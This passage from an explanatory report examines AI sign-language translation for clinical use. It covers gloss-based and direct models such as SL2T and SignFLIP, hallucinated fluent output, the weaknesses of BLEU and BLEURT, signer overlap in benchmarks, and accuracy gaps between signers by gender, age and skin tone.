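| Raises her eyebrows while signing "climb stairs" | This is a condition: "if" or "when" | CLIMB-STAIRS |
| Signs "hurt" in front of her chest | The pain is in her chest | HURT |
| Tenses her face during "hurt" | The pain is severe | Nothing |

A text generator that received only these glosses could reasonably write "I climbed the stairs and got hurt." The doctor would then look for an injury from a fall, even though the patient described a possible symptom of heart disease. Linguists can add notes on eyebrows and location to a gloss, but doing so makes labelling even slower.

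Some systems lose less information by using glosses only for an extra task during training. The text generator still receives the visual features, so it can use information missing from the glosses. An and colleagues identify SLRT, a 2020 network, as one of the first to combine CTC with sentence translation in this way. When later teams tested SLRT on CSL-Daily, it scored 11.8 BLEU with glosses and 3.0 without them.

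It is hard to get enough data with glosses. Glosses have no common standard, and producing them takes time and expert knowledge (Hamidullah, Yazdani and colleagues, 2025, *SONAR-SLT*). CSL-Daily, which has glosses, contains 23 hours of signing, while YouTube-ASL, a collection of captioned videos without glosses, contains 984. As researchers learned to use collections like YouTube-ASL, the advantage of glosses disappeared. In An and colleagues' list of results on CSL-Daily, the best system without glosses scores 27.4 BLEU and the best with them scores 25.8.

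### Translating directly

A direct translator usually has two parts. The encoder converts the frames into a series of vectors, each of which reflects both its own frame and the frames around it. The decoder, which works like a language model, then writes the sentence one piece at a time, where a piece is a word or part of a word. At every step, it calculates how probable each possible next piece is:

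P(sentence | video) = Π p(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁, video)

Here yₜ is the next piece, and y₁ … yₜ₋₁ are the pieces already written. The decoder can use any part of the video at any step, so the words need not follow the order of the signs. Training requires only videos with translations, such as captions, and the vocabulary has no fixed limit.

Progress is best documented on FLEURS-ASL, a benchmark in which five certified Deaf interpreters signed 1,749 English sentences from Wikipedia. Tanzer (2024) trained a landmark-based model on YouTube-ASL that scored 37.2 on BLEURT, which estimates how close a translation's meaning is to the original sentence. General-purpose AI models of the time scored up to 32.2 with almost no understanding of ASL, so a score in the thirties is close to the bottom of the usable scale.

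In *Scaling Sign Language Translation*, Zhang, Tanzer and Firat (2024) then tested the effect of more training data. With about 2,800 hours of ASL videos, the smallest version of their best-performing model scored 44.8 on the sentences signed by one of the five interpreters. With about 6,600 hours in many sign languages, it scored 52.5. A version more than six times larger gained only 0.2 points more. Adding ordinary text translations to the training data often helped too, because it gave the model practice at writing in the target language.

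### SL2T

Google DeepMind took this approach much further with SL2T (sign-language-to-text), which it released in August 2026 for dictation on phones. The company trained it on more than 100,000 hours of data in over 50 sign languages, about a quarter of it ASL. Training on many languages worked better than training on one, presumably because sign languages share handshapes and ways of using space and the face.

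MediaPipe Holistic runs on the phone and finds the landmarks. The phone sends their coordinates to a server, where SL2T turns them directly into text while the person is still signing. The developers also worked on left-handed signing and on one-handed signing for people holding the phone. The one-handed work may also help a patient with a drip in one hand. The developers tried to stop the model from writing text when nobody is signing.

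Using landmarks limits what SL2T can detect. Tanzer, who also worked on SL2T, noted in 2024 that MediaPipe's landmarks do not capture the tongue. In ASL, "late" and "not yet" can have the same hand movement, with the tongue slightly out for "not yet". A model that received only these landmarks would have to use other clues, such as a headshake, to tell "I took it late" from "I haven't taken it yet".

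SL2T scored 70 BLEURT on FLEURS-ASL without any training on that benchmark.

| Translator | Sign language training data | BLEURT on FLEURS-ASL |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, a general-purpose model (2024) | Not known | 32.2, on 40 sentences |
| Tanzer's model (2024) | 984 hours | 37.2 |
| Zhang, Tanzer and Firat's largest model (2024) | About 6,600 hours | 52.7, on one interpreter's sentences |
| SL2T (2026) | More than 100,000 hours | 70 |
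| A native Deaf signer | – | 64.6, on 40 sentences |

The improvement in two years is very large, even allowing for the different sets of sentences. But the comparison with the Deaf signer does not show that SL2T understands ASL better than a person, because the human score comes from one person who translated 40 sentences without seeing what came before them, and BLEURT can take points off a correct translation that is worded differently. Tanzer also warns that the original sentences come from Wikipedia and may be in the text used to train language models. This could make the expected wording easier for a model to produce.

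The human translator made errors. In one clip, the interpreter held the handshape for 6 at an angle that hid part of it, and the translator read "6,500" as "2,500". In health care, a translator could misread a dose in the same way.

FLEURS-ASL is also quite unlike a medical consultation. The interpreters spent five or six hours preparing for each hour of signing and recorded themselves against clean backgrounds. The sentences are mostly in the third person, with no dialogue. A patient in pain, answering a doctor's questions in her own words, would be a harder test.

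### What SL2T gets wrong

Google DeepMind published five sentences with SL2T's translations and named the kinds of error that remain. Most of the five translations are very good. For example, SL2T correctly conveyed that the Cook Islands have no cities and consist of 15 islands, and it named the two main islands correctly. The company did not analyse the errors in detail, but ASL grammar and the design of such models suggest likely causes.

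The best-known error is "grey" for "prey", in a sentence about a feathered dinosaur. The handshapes for P and G both extend the index finger, and an important difference is the position of the middle finger. In rapid spelling, the hand may hold the first letter for only a few frames before it moves towards R. If the tracker misplaces the middle finger in those frames, the coordinates may fit G better. A spelling check would not catch the error, because "grey" is also a word. The context did not prevent it either, and SL2T's output was "eats grey", although "eats prey" is far more likely English.

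In the same sentence, SL2T left out the dinosaur's claws. The interpreter had shown them with a classifier, a handshape that stands for a type of object and that the signer places and moves to show what the object looks like or does. Signers adapt classifiers to what they are describing, so that exact form may never have appeared in the training data. The decoder can also produce a grammatical sentence without accounting for everything in the video. Patients may well use classifiers to show the shape of a rash or the path of a pain, and if the model left one out, the text would have no visible gap.

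SL2T also changed the tense of a sentence about a rugby tournament, from "kicked off" to "start". ASL verbs do not change form for past and present. A signer usually sets the time once, for example by signing "yesterday", and that time applies until they change it. If a clip begins after that point, the decoder has to produce a tense without evidence for it. In a consultation, the same error could turn "I took blood thinners" into "I take blood thinners".

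The company also named passive sentences as a weakness. In English, a patient can say "I was given insulin" without mentioning who gave it. ASL has no direct equivalent of this verb form, but a signer can show who did what to whom by directing the verb, positioning the body or leaving out the person acting. If the model misreads those cues, it could write "I gave insulin".

The last problem is rare signs. Training data contains few examples of them, so the model is biased towards more common signs that look similar. This is a particular concern for clinics because much medical vocabulary is rare in captioned videos. The company chose the published examples as illustrations, so they do not show how often any of these errors occur.

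### Research models

SignFLIP, an academic model from 2026, uses about 600,000 to 700,000 clips with text, far less data than SL2T. It keeps 69 landmarks, passes them through a graph network similar to ST-GCN and sends the result to mT5, a multilingual language model.

An and colleagues trained it in stages. They first hid several frames in a row and trained the network to reconstruct them. If they had hidden single frames, the network could have simply averaged the frames on either side. At the same time, they trained it to match each clip to its own sentence among the others in the batch, again using a softmax, but over sentences instead of signs. They then trained the graph network and mT5 together to write translations.

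On How2Sign, a set of instructional ASL videos, SignFLIP scored 15.1 BLEU and 49.8 BLEURT. Tanzer gives approximate human scores of 19.8 and 56.6 for a sample of the same benchmark. SignFLIP scored 19.8 BLEU and 59.4 BLEURT on OpenASL, another set of ASL videos, and 26.1 BLEU on CSL-Daily. These figures are not directly comparable with SL2T's 70, which comes from different sentences.

A more powerful language model produced worse translations in one test. Without the first training stage, mT5 scored 18.2 BLEU on Chinese television news, while Qwen3, a newer general-purpose model, scored 5.2. The researchers suggest that Qwen3 was harder to adapt to input so different from its training text.

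SignFLIP can also turn text into a moving skeleton that signs, which a clinic would need for the doctor's side of the conversation, but this part is much less developed. On a scale from 1 to 5, professional signers rated the results an average of 1.7 for ASL and 1.9 for Chinese Sign Language. Skeletons taken from real signing scored only about 3.5, so viewers lose much of the meaning when they see points and lines instead of a person.

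SONAR-SLT, whose code and model are public, compresses a whole signed sentence into one vector that represents its meaning independently of any language. A decoder can then write that meaning in any of several languages, so a patient who uses German Sign Language could in principle communicate with an English-speaking doctor without a separate translation step. So far, its developers have tested it only on German weather forecasts and everyday Chinese sentences.

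### Fluent sentences that nobody signed

Some of SignFLIP's errors read like ordinary English. One signer said "I transferred to Ohio state school and stayed there for two years." SignFLIP translated this as "I transferred to Ohio for educational school two years ago", turning a length of time into a date. The same error about a drug would confuse how long a patient took it with when she started or stopped. Another signer advised care when cleaning the cages of birds that can fly. The translation began with a warning to be careful but ended with "you don't have to worry about another thing."

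These errors arise because the decoder chooses each word using both the video and the words it has already written. Its training on text makes it very good at continuing a sentence plausibly. Clear video can provide enough evidence to outweigh the most plausible continuation, but when a hand is blurred or a sign is unfamiliar, the video may support one word only slightly more than others, and the decoder then picks the word most likely to come next in written text.

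A simplified calculation shows the effect:

p(word | video, text so far) ∝ p(word | text so far) × p(video | word)

Suppose a patient is answering a question about penicillin, and the language model's training makes "allergic" far more likely than "not allergic", at 95% to 5%. The patient shakes her head. If the tracker captures the headshake clearly, the video might be 50 times more probable if she means "not allergic" than if she means "allergic". Combining this with the language model's probabilities raises "not allergic" from 5% to 72%. If her head is partly out of the picture, the video might be only twice as probable, and "not allergic" reaches only 10%. The system then writes "I am allergic to penicillin", and the wording gives no sign that the headshake was unclear. These numbers are invented, and a decoder does not perform this calculation explicitly, but it balances the video against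 the language model in a similar way.

Hamidullah, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Grounding or Guessing?*, measured this balance in two translation models, one trained with glosses and one without. They ran each decoder with the correct video, with no video and with the wrong video. They then compared the probability of each word:

margin = log p(word | correct video) − log p(word | no video or wrong video)

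The second term uses the higher of the two probabilities. If a word has a probability of 90% with the correct video and 5% without it, the margin is 2.9, and the word clearly depends on the signing. If the probability without the correct video is 85%, the margin is only 0.06, and the decoder would probably have written that word whatever the person signed.

The model trained without glosses had many more words with low margins and more often added content the signer had not expressed. In another test, the researchers forced both models to begin a German weather forecast with "ab den", meaning "from the". The gloss-free model continued with afternoon rain or snow easing in the Alps, which fitted the opening words but not the signing. The other model soon returned to the signer's message, a storm system over the North Sea that would bring snow.

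Glosses seem to help because they force the network to identify individual signs during training. But the comparison involved only one model of each kind, and the two differed in other ways. *A Critical Study of Automatic Evaluation in Sign Language Translation* (2025) cites a manual analysis in which SLTUNET, despite being trained with glosses, often produced text with little connection to the video.

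SL2T also works without glosses, but its output may depend more on the signing because its training set was much larger. Neither Hamidullah's team nor Google DeepMind has published this kind of measurement for SL2T.

The most extreme published example comes from Gemini 1.5 Pro, a general-purpose model that had not learned ASL. In 2024, Tanzer gave it a clip about the law that first united the American states, and the model produced "It is September. It's time to go back to school!" A doctor could recognize that as nonsense during a consultation, but a wrong tense or a missing "not" would fit the conversation and be much harder to notice.

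## How accuracy is measured

The recogniser in the PopSign phone game is more than 99% accurate, while SL2T scored 70 BLEURT. These figures measure different things, so they do not show that the game is better at reading signing. PopSign's figure is the share of clips for which the software picked the right sign out of five. SL2T's is an average estimate of how close its sentences come in meaning to a reference translation, which the testers treat as correct. It is not the percentage of sentences that were right, and a Deaf signer whose translations Tanzer considered good scored 64.6 on the same benchmark.

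A clinician needs to know how often a system gets a dose wrong or leaves out the word "not", and cannot calculate this from either number.

### Scores for signs and words

Top-1 accuracy is the share of clips for which the system's first guess is right. It can hide serious weakness on one important sign, so researchers also calculate precision and recall for each sign:

precision = correct detections / all detections

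recall = correct detections / all real occurrences

Suppose a clinic tests a recogniser on 1,000 clips, of which 50 show the sign ALLERGY. The system labels 30 of those 50 correctly and mislabels 10 clips of other signs as ALLERGY. It labels all the other clips correctly. Its precision for ALLERGY is 30/40, or 75%, and its recall is 30/50, or 60%. Its top-1 accuracy across all 1,000 clips is 97%, even though it misses 20 of the 50 ALLERGY clips.

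For continuous signing, the usual measure is the word error rate, which is calculated like the character error rate in fingerspelling but counts substituted, deleted and inserted words or glosses. *American Sign Language Translation Using Wearable Inertial and Electromyography Sensors* also uses a sentence error rate, the share of sentences with at least one mistake. This can be much higher than the word error rate. If a system gets 5% of words wrong and the errors fall at random, about 40% of ten-word sentences will contain at least one error.

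### BLEU and a missed dose

Word error rate suits a transcript, which has one correct form. A translation can be right in many different wordings, and the traditional score for it is BLEU:

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^¼

Here p₁ is the share of words in the system's sentence that also occur in the reference, and p₂, p₃ and p₄ are the same for runs of two, three and four words. A repeated word counts as a match only as many times as it occurs in the reference. BP, the brevity penalty, keeps a system from scoring well by producing only the few words most likely to be correct. It is 1 if the output is longer than the reference, and otherwise e^(1 − r/c), where r is the length of the reference and c the length of the output. Researchers usually multiply the result by 100.

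Suppose a patient signs to her doctor, "I did not take my 5 mg dose of warfarin this morning." Warfarin is a blood thinner, and the doctor may use this answer to decide on the next dose. One system drops the "not", which reverses the meaning, while another rewords the sentence without changing its meaning.

| | "I did take my 5 mg dose of warfarin this morning" | "This morning I missed my 5 mg dose of warfarin" |
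|---|---|---|
| Matching single words | 11 of 11 | 9 of 10 |
| Matching pairs | 9 of 10 | 6 of 9 |
| Matching runs of three | 7 of 9 | 4 of 8 |
| Matching runs of four | 6 of 8 | 3 of 7 |
| Brevity penalty | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| BLEU | 78 | 49 |
| Word error rate | 8% | 50% |

The sentence that could lead to an overdose scores much higher on both measures. BLEU gives "not" no more weight than "of", and it cannot match "missed" with "did not take". In practice, researchers pool the counts over a whole test set instead of scoring one sentence, which reduces the effect of chance differences in wording but does not solve this problem.

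BLEURT, a neural network trained on people's ratings of translations, is meant to deal with rewording. Unlike the scores in the table above, a BLEURT score can't be checked by hand, so its reliability has to be tested by experiment.

### Familiar signers and familiar sentences

A score also depends on who and what is in the test. The most common flaw is testing a system on people whose signing was in its training data. Signers differ in speed, size of movement and how they form handshapes, and a network can learn these habits. A signer-independent test uses only people who do not appear in the training data. This is the relevant test for a clinic, because a new patient will almost never have been in that data.

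Pal, Huber and colleagues (2023), in *On the Importance of Signer Overlap for Sign Language Detection*, measured how accuracy changes when the same people appear in training and test data. The task was very simple: deciding whether a person in a video is signing at all. One collection, of German recordings, had no list of who appeared in each video, so they used face-matching software to group the videos by person. Of the 121 people in the existing test set, 89 were also in the training set. A model was right 89.0% of the time for those 89 people and 85.3% for the other 32. In a second collection, taken from YouTube, earlier researchers had cut each video into short segments and shuffled them, so segments of the same video were in both the training and test sets. When Pal and colleagues kept each video within a single set, accuracy fell from 89.3% to 83.7%.

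The loss is much larger in translation. In *Rethinking Sign Language Translation*, Artiaga, Kamila and colleagues (2025) used Phoenix, the field's most popular benchmark, which has about 8,000 sentences from German television weather forecasts with nine interpreters. All nine appear in both its training and test sets. The researchers retrained three translation systems nine times each, leaving out a different signer each time and testing on that person.

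| System | BLEU, familiar signers | BLEU, new signers (average of nine) |
|---|---|---|
| GFSLT-VLP | 21.4 | 10.5 |
| GASLT | 15.7 | 10.2 |
| SignCL | 22.7 | 4.2 |

The system with the best score on the standard test had the worst score with new signers. SignCL translated one forecast of a mostly clear night as rain between Rhineland-Palatinate and Brandenburg. The change of signers may not explain the whole drop, since the researchers kept each system's original settings and the two columns cover different sentences. Results also varied widely between signers. GFSLT-VLP scored 17.3 for one and 3.6 for another.

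Researchers can easily put the same people in both the training and test data by accident. *SLTUNET* (2023) describes a different German test set for which the researchers assigned whole recordings at random, and 18 of the 20 test signers were also in the training data. The wearable-sensor study also divided its 2,400 samples at random, so one person's recordings could end up in both sets.

Test sentences can also resemble training sentences. In *Critical analysis of datasets for sign language translation*, Alkain, Núñez-Marcos and colleagues (2026) compared each Phoenix test sentence with the most similar training sentence. About 5% were identical, mostly because weather forecasts open and close with the same phrases. They then split the test set into quarters by similarity. The translation model GFSLT-VLP scored 4.6 BLEU on the least similar quarter and 56.0 on the most similar, and 16%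 of all its output sentences were exact copies of training sentences.

The same researchers trained GFSLT-VLP on LSE-Health, which has 7,738 sentences in Spanish Sign Language from the YouTube channel of Galicia's health department. In this test, one of the few published on health content, the system scored only 4.3 BLEU. More than a quarter of its output was training sentences copied word for word, so a doctor using it would sometimes have received a fluent statement about health taken from someone else's video.

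### Small vocabularies, studios and interpreters

Accuracy percentages from PopSign and from Atwell and colleagues' test are not comparable, because PopSign has five choices and the other test has 2,731 signs. Guessing alone would be right 20% of the time on PopSign and about 0.04% of the time on the other test.

Translation benchmarks can be similarly narrow. The Phoenix test set contains about 1,000 different German words, and all but 59 also occur in the training set. Patients will mention drugs, places and relatives that no system has seen in training.

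Recording conditions matter as well. Alkain and colleagues list 36 public datasets for sign language translation. They classify 25 as coming from laboratories, television or both, and only one as coming from phones. Television signing usually comes from interpreters. *Lost in Translation, Found in Embeddings* (2025) uses the largest British collection, which has more than 1,400 hours of interpreted broadcasts. Interpreters sign clearly, face the camera and follow a spoken script, so their signing may be closer to the sentence the machine has to reproduce than a patient's own account of her illness would be.

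### Building FLEURS-ASL

FLEURS-ASL, the source of SL2T's score, avoids several of these problems. Tanzer built it independently of any training set, from sentences already available in 200 written languages. The certified interpreters also needed experience translating written English and their own recording equipment. Each candidate first translated one article as a paid trial.

Tanzer also preferred people with few videos on YouTube, because models are trained on YouTube videos. This could not be a firm rule, because too few qualified interpreters were willing to appear in public recordings. The training data for a system trained on web video may therefore include videos of some of the five people.

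The interpreters signed each article's sentences in their original order. Tanzer, a proficient but non-native signer, checked all the recordings and marked where each sentence began and ended. Two of the interpreters, who worked faster than the others, re-recorded passages where they had left out details. The finished recordings last about seven and a half hours.

The benchmark comes with three ways of dividing the material. The first is for systems that have never trained on the benchmark, the second tests on new signers after some training on it, and the third deliberately includes the same signers in both the training and test sets. Researchers can therefore measure the effect of this overlap, which could otherwise go unnoticed.

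Even among these five professionals, signing varied widely. One interpreter took a median of 10 seconds per sentence and another took 23, though the English sentences were about equally long. One of the five is left-handed. Tanzer acknowledges that the group covers a limited range of ages and skin tones.

### What the metrics reward

Three recent studies tested the scoring methods themselves. *A Critical Study of Automatic Evaluation in Sign Language Translation* compared six methods on four systems' translations of the Phoenix dataset. When a language model reworded every translation without changing its meaning, BLEU fell by more than half for all four systems, from 28.2 to 12.7 for the best one. BLEURT rose slightly for all four.

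The researchers used another language model to sort the translations by how much invented content they contained, and every metric's score fell as the amount increased. However, they suspect that BLEURT and the language-model judges are too lenient on small errors in sentences that read well.

In one example selected from a study, the forecast was that the weather would gradually calm down over the weekend, but a system wrote that the weekend would bring calm and quite dry winter weather. A language-model judge gave this 65 out of 100, and gave 85 to a reworded version with the same error. The study covers only weather forecasts and includes no human ratings, so it cannot show how lenient the judge is toward well-worded errors. But a dropped "not" in a well-formed sentence is the kind of error that such a judge could score too leniently.

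A more direct test is whether someone reading the translation can answer questions about what the person signed. For *SLU-2K*, Testa, Baraldi and colleagues (2026) had a language model write multiple-choice questions from the reference sentences of Phoenix and CSL-Daily, the set of everyday Chinese sentences. They removed any question that a model could answer without seeing the sentence, which left 2,350. Twenty people checked over a fifth of these and rated them highly. A language model then answers the questions using only a system's translations, and its answers determine the system's score.

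Two systems with similar BLEU scores on Phoenix, 25.7 and 24.3, answered 75.2% and 68.5% of the benchmark's questions correctly. The gap was widest for questions about numbers, at 77.6% and 66.8%. On CSL-Daily, the better system answered 56.7% of all questions correctly but only 25.3% of those about numbers. Phoenix's weather forecasts repeat a small range of temperatures, which may explain the higher scores for numbers there. Doses, dates and phone numbers are more like the numbers in CSL-Daily. The benchmark has no category for negation.

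In *Beyond BLEU*, Ranum, Fish and colleagues (2026) covered both hands in every frame of the Phoenix test set, and three of the six systems they tested kept 80% to 83% of their BLEU score. The scores should have fallen much further if BLEU measured how well a system reads signing. With the hands and face both covered, the five systems trained without glosses still averaged 7.3 BLEU. The best and worst of the six systems were only 2.5 points apart on unaltered video, so a difference that researchers might report as progress is smaller than the score a system can get while seeing almost none of the signing.

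The masks followed the outline of the hands, so some handshapes may have remained recognisable. Solid boxes lowered performance by roughly another ten percentage points but did not change the pattern. When random noise replaced the visual information, every system dropped to 1.2 BLEU or less. The systems were therefore using something in the picture, perhaps the arms and the mouth, and filling in the rest from what they had learned about forecasts.

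A sign language translation system can easily gain BLEU points for words that its language model supplies without using the video of the patient. Ranum and colleagues calculated that 37% of the score came from words such as "in", "the" and "of", many of which have no counterpart in the signing.

Their alternative is also a set of questions, and this one covers negation, quantity and time. They tested it on pairs of written sentences in seven languages. The sentences in each pair share most of their words but do not always mean the same thing. A good score should rank a true paraphrase above a pair with changed meaning. BLEU did so 61% of the time and the questions 83%, where guessing would give 50%.

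The six systems also ranked differently on the questions than on BLEU. On Phoenix, the five without glosses answered between 52.6% and 56.2% of the questions correctly, too close to separate, while the one trained with glosses answered 65.5% correctly. That system had been slightly behind the leader on BLEU. Glosses may therefore have remained an advantage for longer than BLEU results suggested, at least for systems trained on small datasets.

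For the warfarin example, four obvious questions would be which drug, what dose, when, and whether the patient took it. The harmless rewording gets all four right and the dangerous sentence gets three. The two sentences are now ranked correctly, but 75% is still a fairly high score for a sentence that reverses the patient's answer. Ranum and colleagues saw the same effect in their English pairs, where sentences with a changed meaning averaged 55.7% because most of the questions were not about the part that had changed. An average over questions is therefore not enough to measure accuracy in medicine.

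### What a medical test set would need

A better design would use pairs of signed sentences that differ in one medically important detail, and count a pair as correct only if the system gets both right. A system that always guesses the more likely sentence would then fail every pair. The examples below are for ASL.

| Content | A pair to tell apart | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | "I am allergic to latex" and "I am not allergic to latex", with only a headshake for "not" | Whether the system uses the face and head |
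| Numbers | "I took 6 tablets" and "I took 9 tablets" | Which finger touches the thumb |
| Body side | Pain on the left and pain on the right | Whether a mirrored picture or a left-handed signer causes a swap |
| Timing | "I stopped the tablets two weeks ago" and "I took the tablets for two weeks" | Points in time against lengths of time |
| Drug names | Celebrex, a painkiller, and Celexa, an antidepressant | Fast fingerspelling of words that look alike |
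| Pain | A sharp pain that comes and goes and a constant dull ache | Movement and facial expression |

The test signers should be Deaf people of different ages and backgrounds who answer a clinician's questions in their own way, and none of them should appear in the training data. Existing medical datasets fall short of this. *ADAT* (2025) introduced MedASL, a set of 500 medical sentences generated by ChatGPT and signed by a single ASL expert. Because it has only one signer, MedASL cannot by itself support a signer-independent test. For the Saudi medical sentences in *Continuous Saudi Sign Language Recognition* (2025), an expert recorded every sentence as a guide, which participants followed, repeating each sentence three times. This makes the data consistent, but patients talking to a clinician have no such guide to follow.

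Some recordings should also show signers in bed, with a drip in one hand or a mask over the mouth. Qualified interpreters should translate the same recordings so that clinics can compare the system with the service they would otherwise book. Deaf signers and clinicians should then judge together which errors could harm someone, and the results should be reported separately for each kind of content and each signer.

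The set would also have to be large. A system that misreads 1% of negated sentences has about a 5% chance of making no errors on 300 of them, but about a 74% chance of making none on 30.

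## Differences in accuracy between signers

Suppose 100 deaf patients use a sign recogniser. It names 90% of signs correctly for 95 of them and 40% for the other five. If everyone signs equally often, its overall accuracy is:

0.95 × 90% + 0.05 × 40% = 87.5%

A hospital that saw only the average could not tell that the system gets most signs wrong for five of its patients. Without those five people in the test, the average would have been 90%.

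The main direct evidence on differences in accuracy between signers comes from Atwell and colleagues. They used ASL Citizen, a dataset of 83,399 clips of single signs, recorded by 52 members of the signing community from a vocabulary of 2,731 signs. They tested two models, I3D, which uses video, and ST-GCN, which uses landmarks, on 11 people who were not in the training data.

### Men and women

Both models were more accurate for the men in the test than for the women. I3D ranked the right sign first for 67.8% of the men's clips and 59.1% of the women's, a gap of 8.6 percentage points before rounding. ST-GCN did so for 68.4% and 52.0%, a gap of 16.4 points.

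Atwell and colleagues summarise such gaps with a parity ratio, where 1 means equal accuracy:

parity = accuracy for women / accuracy for men

For I3D this is 59.1/67.8, or 0.87. For ST-GCN it is 52.0/68.4, or 0.76.

The parity ratio has to be read together with the accuracy figures. A model that is 48% accurate for women and 50% for men has a parity of 0.96, but it serves both groups far worse than a model that scores 81% and 90% and has a parity of 0.90. Parity can also make a serious difference in error rates look small. At 94% for women and 98% for men, parity is again 0.96, yet the model is wrong three times as often for women. In medicine, the ratio of error rates is often more informative. ST-GCN was wrong for 48.0% of the women's clips and 31.6% of the men's, so its error rate was about one and a half times as high for women.

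The test set included only six women and five men. Across these signers, I3D's accuracy ranged from 46.5% to 74.7%, and ST-GCN's from 43.9% to 78.9%. The woman with the lowest score on I3D, who sometimes repeated the sign within a clip, had the highest score of any woman on ST-GCN, so changing the model can change which signers it recognizes poorly. Without her, the gap between women and men on I3D would shrink to about 6 percentage points.

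With only 11 signers, the true gap could be much smaller or larger than the measured one. If each signer counts as one observation, the published scores give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6 to 27 points for ST-GCN. The interval for I3D is about −1 to 19 points, which includes zero. More clips of the same people would hardly narrow these ranges, because the uncertainty comes from the small number of signers.

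Women made up 60% of the people in the training set, so a shortage of women in the training data does not explain the gap. When Atwell and colleagues trained ST-GCN on women alone, it became much less accurate overall and was still more accurate on men (29.1%) than on women (20.6%). These women's clips may have been harder to recognize regardless of the training data. The participants differed in lighting and background, and some mouthed the word or fingerspelled it before signing.

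### Age, speed and picture quality

Accuracy did not fall steadily with age. I3D scored 67.0% for people in their twenties, 56.9% for those in their thirties, 54.9% for those in their fifties and 70.2% for those in their sixties. ST-GCN also did best on the signers in their sixties. However, each age group had only two or three people, and nobody in the test set gave an age in the forties or seventies. A hospital therefore cannot assume from these results that the models would work well for patients aged 80.

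The way a person signed in a given clip had a clearer effect on accuracy. Both models were least accurate on clips that were unusually short or long for the sign. I3D was right for 67.0% of clips slightly longer than average and 38.5% of those more than two standard deviations longer, possibly because it fits every clip into 64 frames and so skips frames in long ones. Women tended to record shorter clips than men, and older participants often paused before or after the sign.

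The researchers also estimated signing speed from how far each hand's landmarks moved in a quarter of a second. They compared each clip with others of the same sign. The table gives top-1 accuracy by the speed of the right hand.

| Speed compared with the average for that sign | I3D | ST-GCN |
|---|---|---|
| More than 2 standard deviations slower | 50.0% | 23.8% |
| 1 to 2 slower | 61.2% | 51.7% |
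| Up to 1 slower | 64.4% | 63.5% |
| Up to 1 faster | 64.2% | 61.5% |
| 1 to 2 faster | 61.6% | 57.4% |
| More than 2 faster | 56.2% | 51.1% |

ST-GCN's accuracy on the slowest clips is worrying for a clinic, where illness or medication may slow a patient's signing. But the slowest group probably contains few clips, and some may show a long pause or a hand the tracker lost rather than slow signing.

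Atwell and colleagues conclude that picture quality predicts accuracy far better than gender or age does, but this is doubtful. They used mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Picture quality scored 0.69 for ST-GCN, about the maximum for a right-or-wrong outcome if the calculation uses natural logarithms, as common software does. Taken literally, this means the quality score would predict almost every result, yet its correlation with I3D's accuracy was only −0.04. The likely explanation is that nearly every clip has a different quality score, so each score identified a single clip. Poor pictures probably make recognition harder, but this analysis does not establish that they matter more than who is signing.

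### Skin tone

Both models were more accurate on average when the signer's skin appeared lighter, although darker tones were more common in the dataset. The pattern was stronger for ST-GCN, which did especially badly on the three darkest tones and also on the lightest.

This is surprising because ST-GCN receives only landmark coordinates, not skin colour. *JSL-DC* (2026), which introduced a dataset of single Japanese signs whose participants were all Japanese, states the usual expectation that landmark methods will handle other skin tones while video methods may have difficulty. But the tracker extracts the landmarks from images that include skin colour, and any errors it makes on a dark hand in poor light pass into the coordinates.

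The skin-tone result is weaker evidence than the gender result. Participants did not state their race or ethnicity, so Atwell and colleagues used software to estimate skin tone from the first frame in each clip where it detected a face. When the software detected the image type automatically, it usually treated the clips as black and white, and its estimates changed when the researchers set it to colour. It could also assign different tones to the same person in different clips. A dim room could make someone's skin look darker and also make their hands harder to track.

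*TrustSkin* (Cabanas, Pedro and Mery, 2025) compared two ways of estimating skin tone in photographs of faces. In bright light, the more common method often classified people with dark skin as having a medium skin tone. Such mistakes can hide a real disparity or create a false one.

Dialect is another possible explanation. Black ASL is a dialect of ASL, and researchers have documented its differences from other varieties since 1965. Some Black participants may have used forms that were rare in the training data. Because the dataset does not record race, the study cannot separate the effect of dialect from that of the camera.

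### Attempts to reduce the gap

Atwell and colleagues tried several ways of making ST-GCN fairer. The most successful was resampling, which shows the model some training clips more often than others. In one version, the chance of repeating a clip was 2^(−100/B), where B is a score that rises as picture quality falls. A clip with a score of 50 had a 25% chance of being repeated, and one with a score of 100 had a 50% chance.

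| Version of ST-GCN | All signers | Women | Men | Parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released with the dataset | 59.4% | 52.0% | 68.4% | 0.76 |
| Comparison model for the resampling tests | 52.4% | 44.1% | 62.4% | 0.71 |
| Repeats clips by length | 54.9% | 46.7% | 64.8% | 0.72 |
| Repeats clips by length, women only | 54.0% | 46.2% | 63.0% | 0.73 |
| Repeats high-quality clips more | 47.2% | 39.5% | 56.5% | 0.70 |
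| Repeats low-quality clips more | 55.8% | 48.0% | 65.2% | 0.74 |

Repeating low-quality clips raised accuracy for both groups compared with the model in the second row, and slightly more for women, so the gap fell from about 18 points to 17. The resulting model was still less accurate and less equal than the best available one, which was originally released with the dataset, so the experiment shows only that resampling can improve a weak model. Repeating high-quality clips reduced both accuracy and parity, perhaps because the model was trained less on difficult pictures.

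Another method adjusted the training labels instead of the choice of clips. This made the results worse, lowering accuracy from 53.2% to 48.2% and parity from 0.75 to 0.71.

### Newer models

Recognition has improved a great deal since 2024, so the 2024 figures no longer show what recognisers can do. In *MoGloss* (2026), a model first trained on a large amount of other signing reached 78.0% top-1 accuracy on ASL Citizen, compared with 61.1% without that earlier training.

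The gap between groups may also have narrowed, but the average accuracy cannot show whether it did. If all 11 test signers contributed equally, an average of 78.0% could come from 78% for everyone, or from about 90% for the men and 68% for the women, which would leave parity at 0.76.

Nobody appears to have repeated the study by Atwell and colleagues with a different group of signers. One difficulty is a lack of suitable data. Sem-Lex, a similar collection of more than 91,000 clips, came out without information about its participants. *Isolated Sign Language Recognition for Icelandic Sign Language* describes its 33 signers, who were all white and mostly women, but states that accuracy was not analyzed for each signer.

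### Left-handed and one-handed signers

About 10% of signers are left-handed, according to Google DeepMind. Their signing is roughly a mirror image of a right-handed person's, so a recogniser trained only on right-handed signers may not recognise it.

At least one study has directly tested whether handedness affects fingerspelling recognition. For *Toward American Sign Language Processing in the Real World* (2023), researchers flipped every left-handed video to look right-handed, then trained a new recogniser. It read 76.0% of letters correctly, compared with 76.1% for the original model, which was trained on both left- and right-handed signing. They concluded that the original model was robust to handedness.

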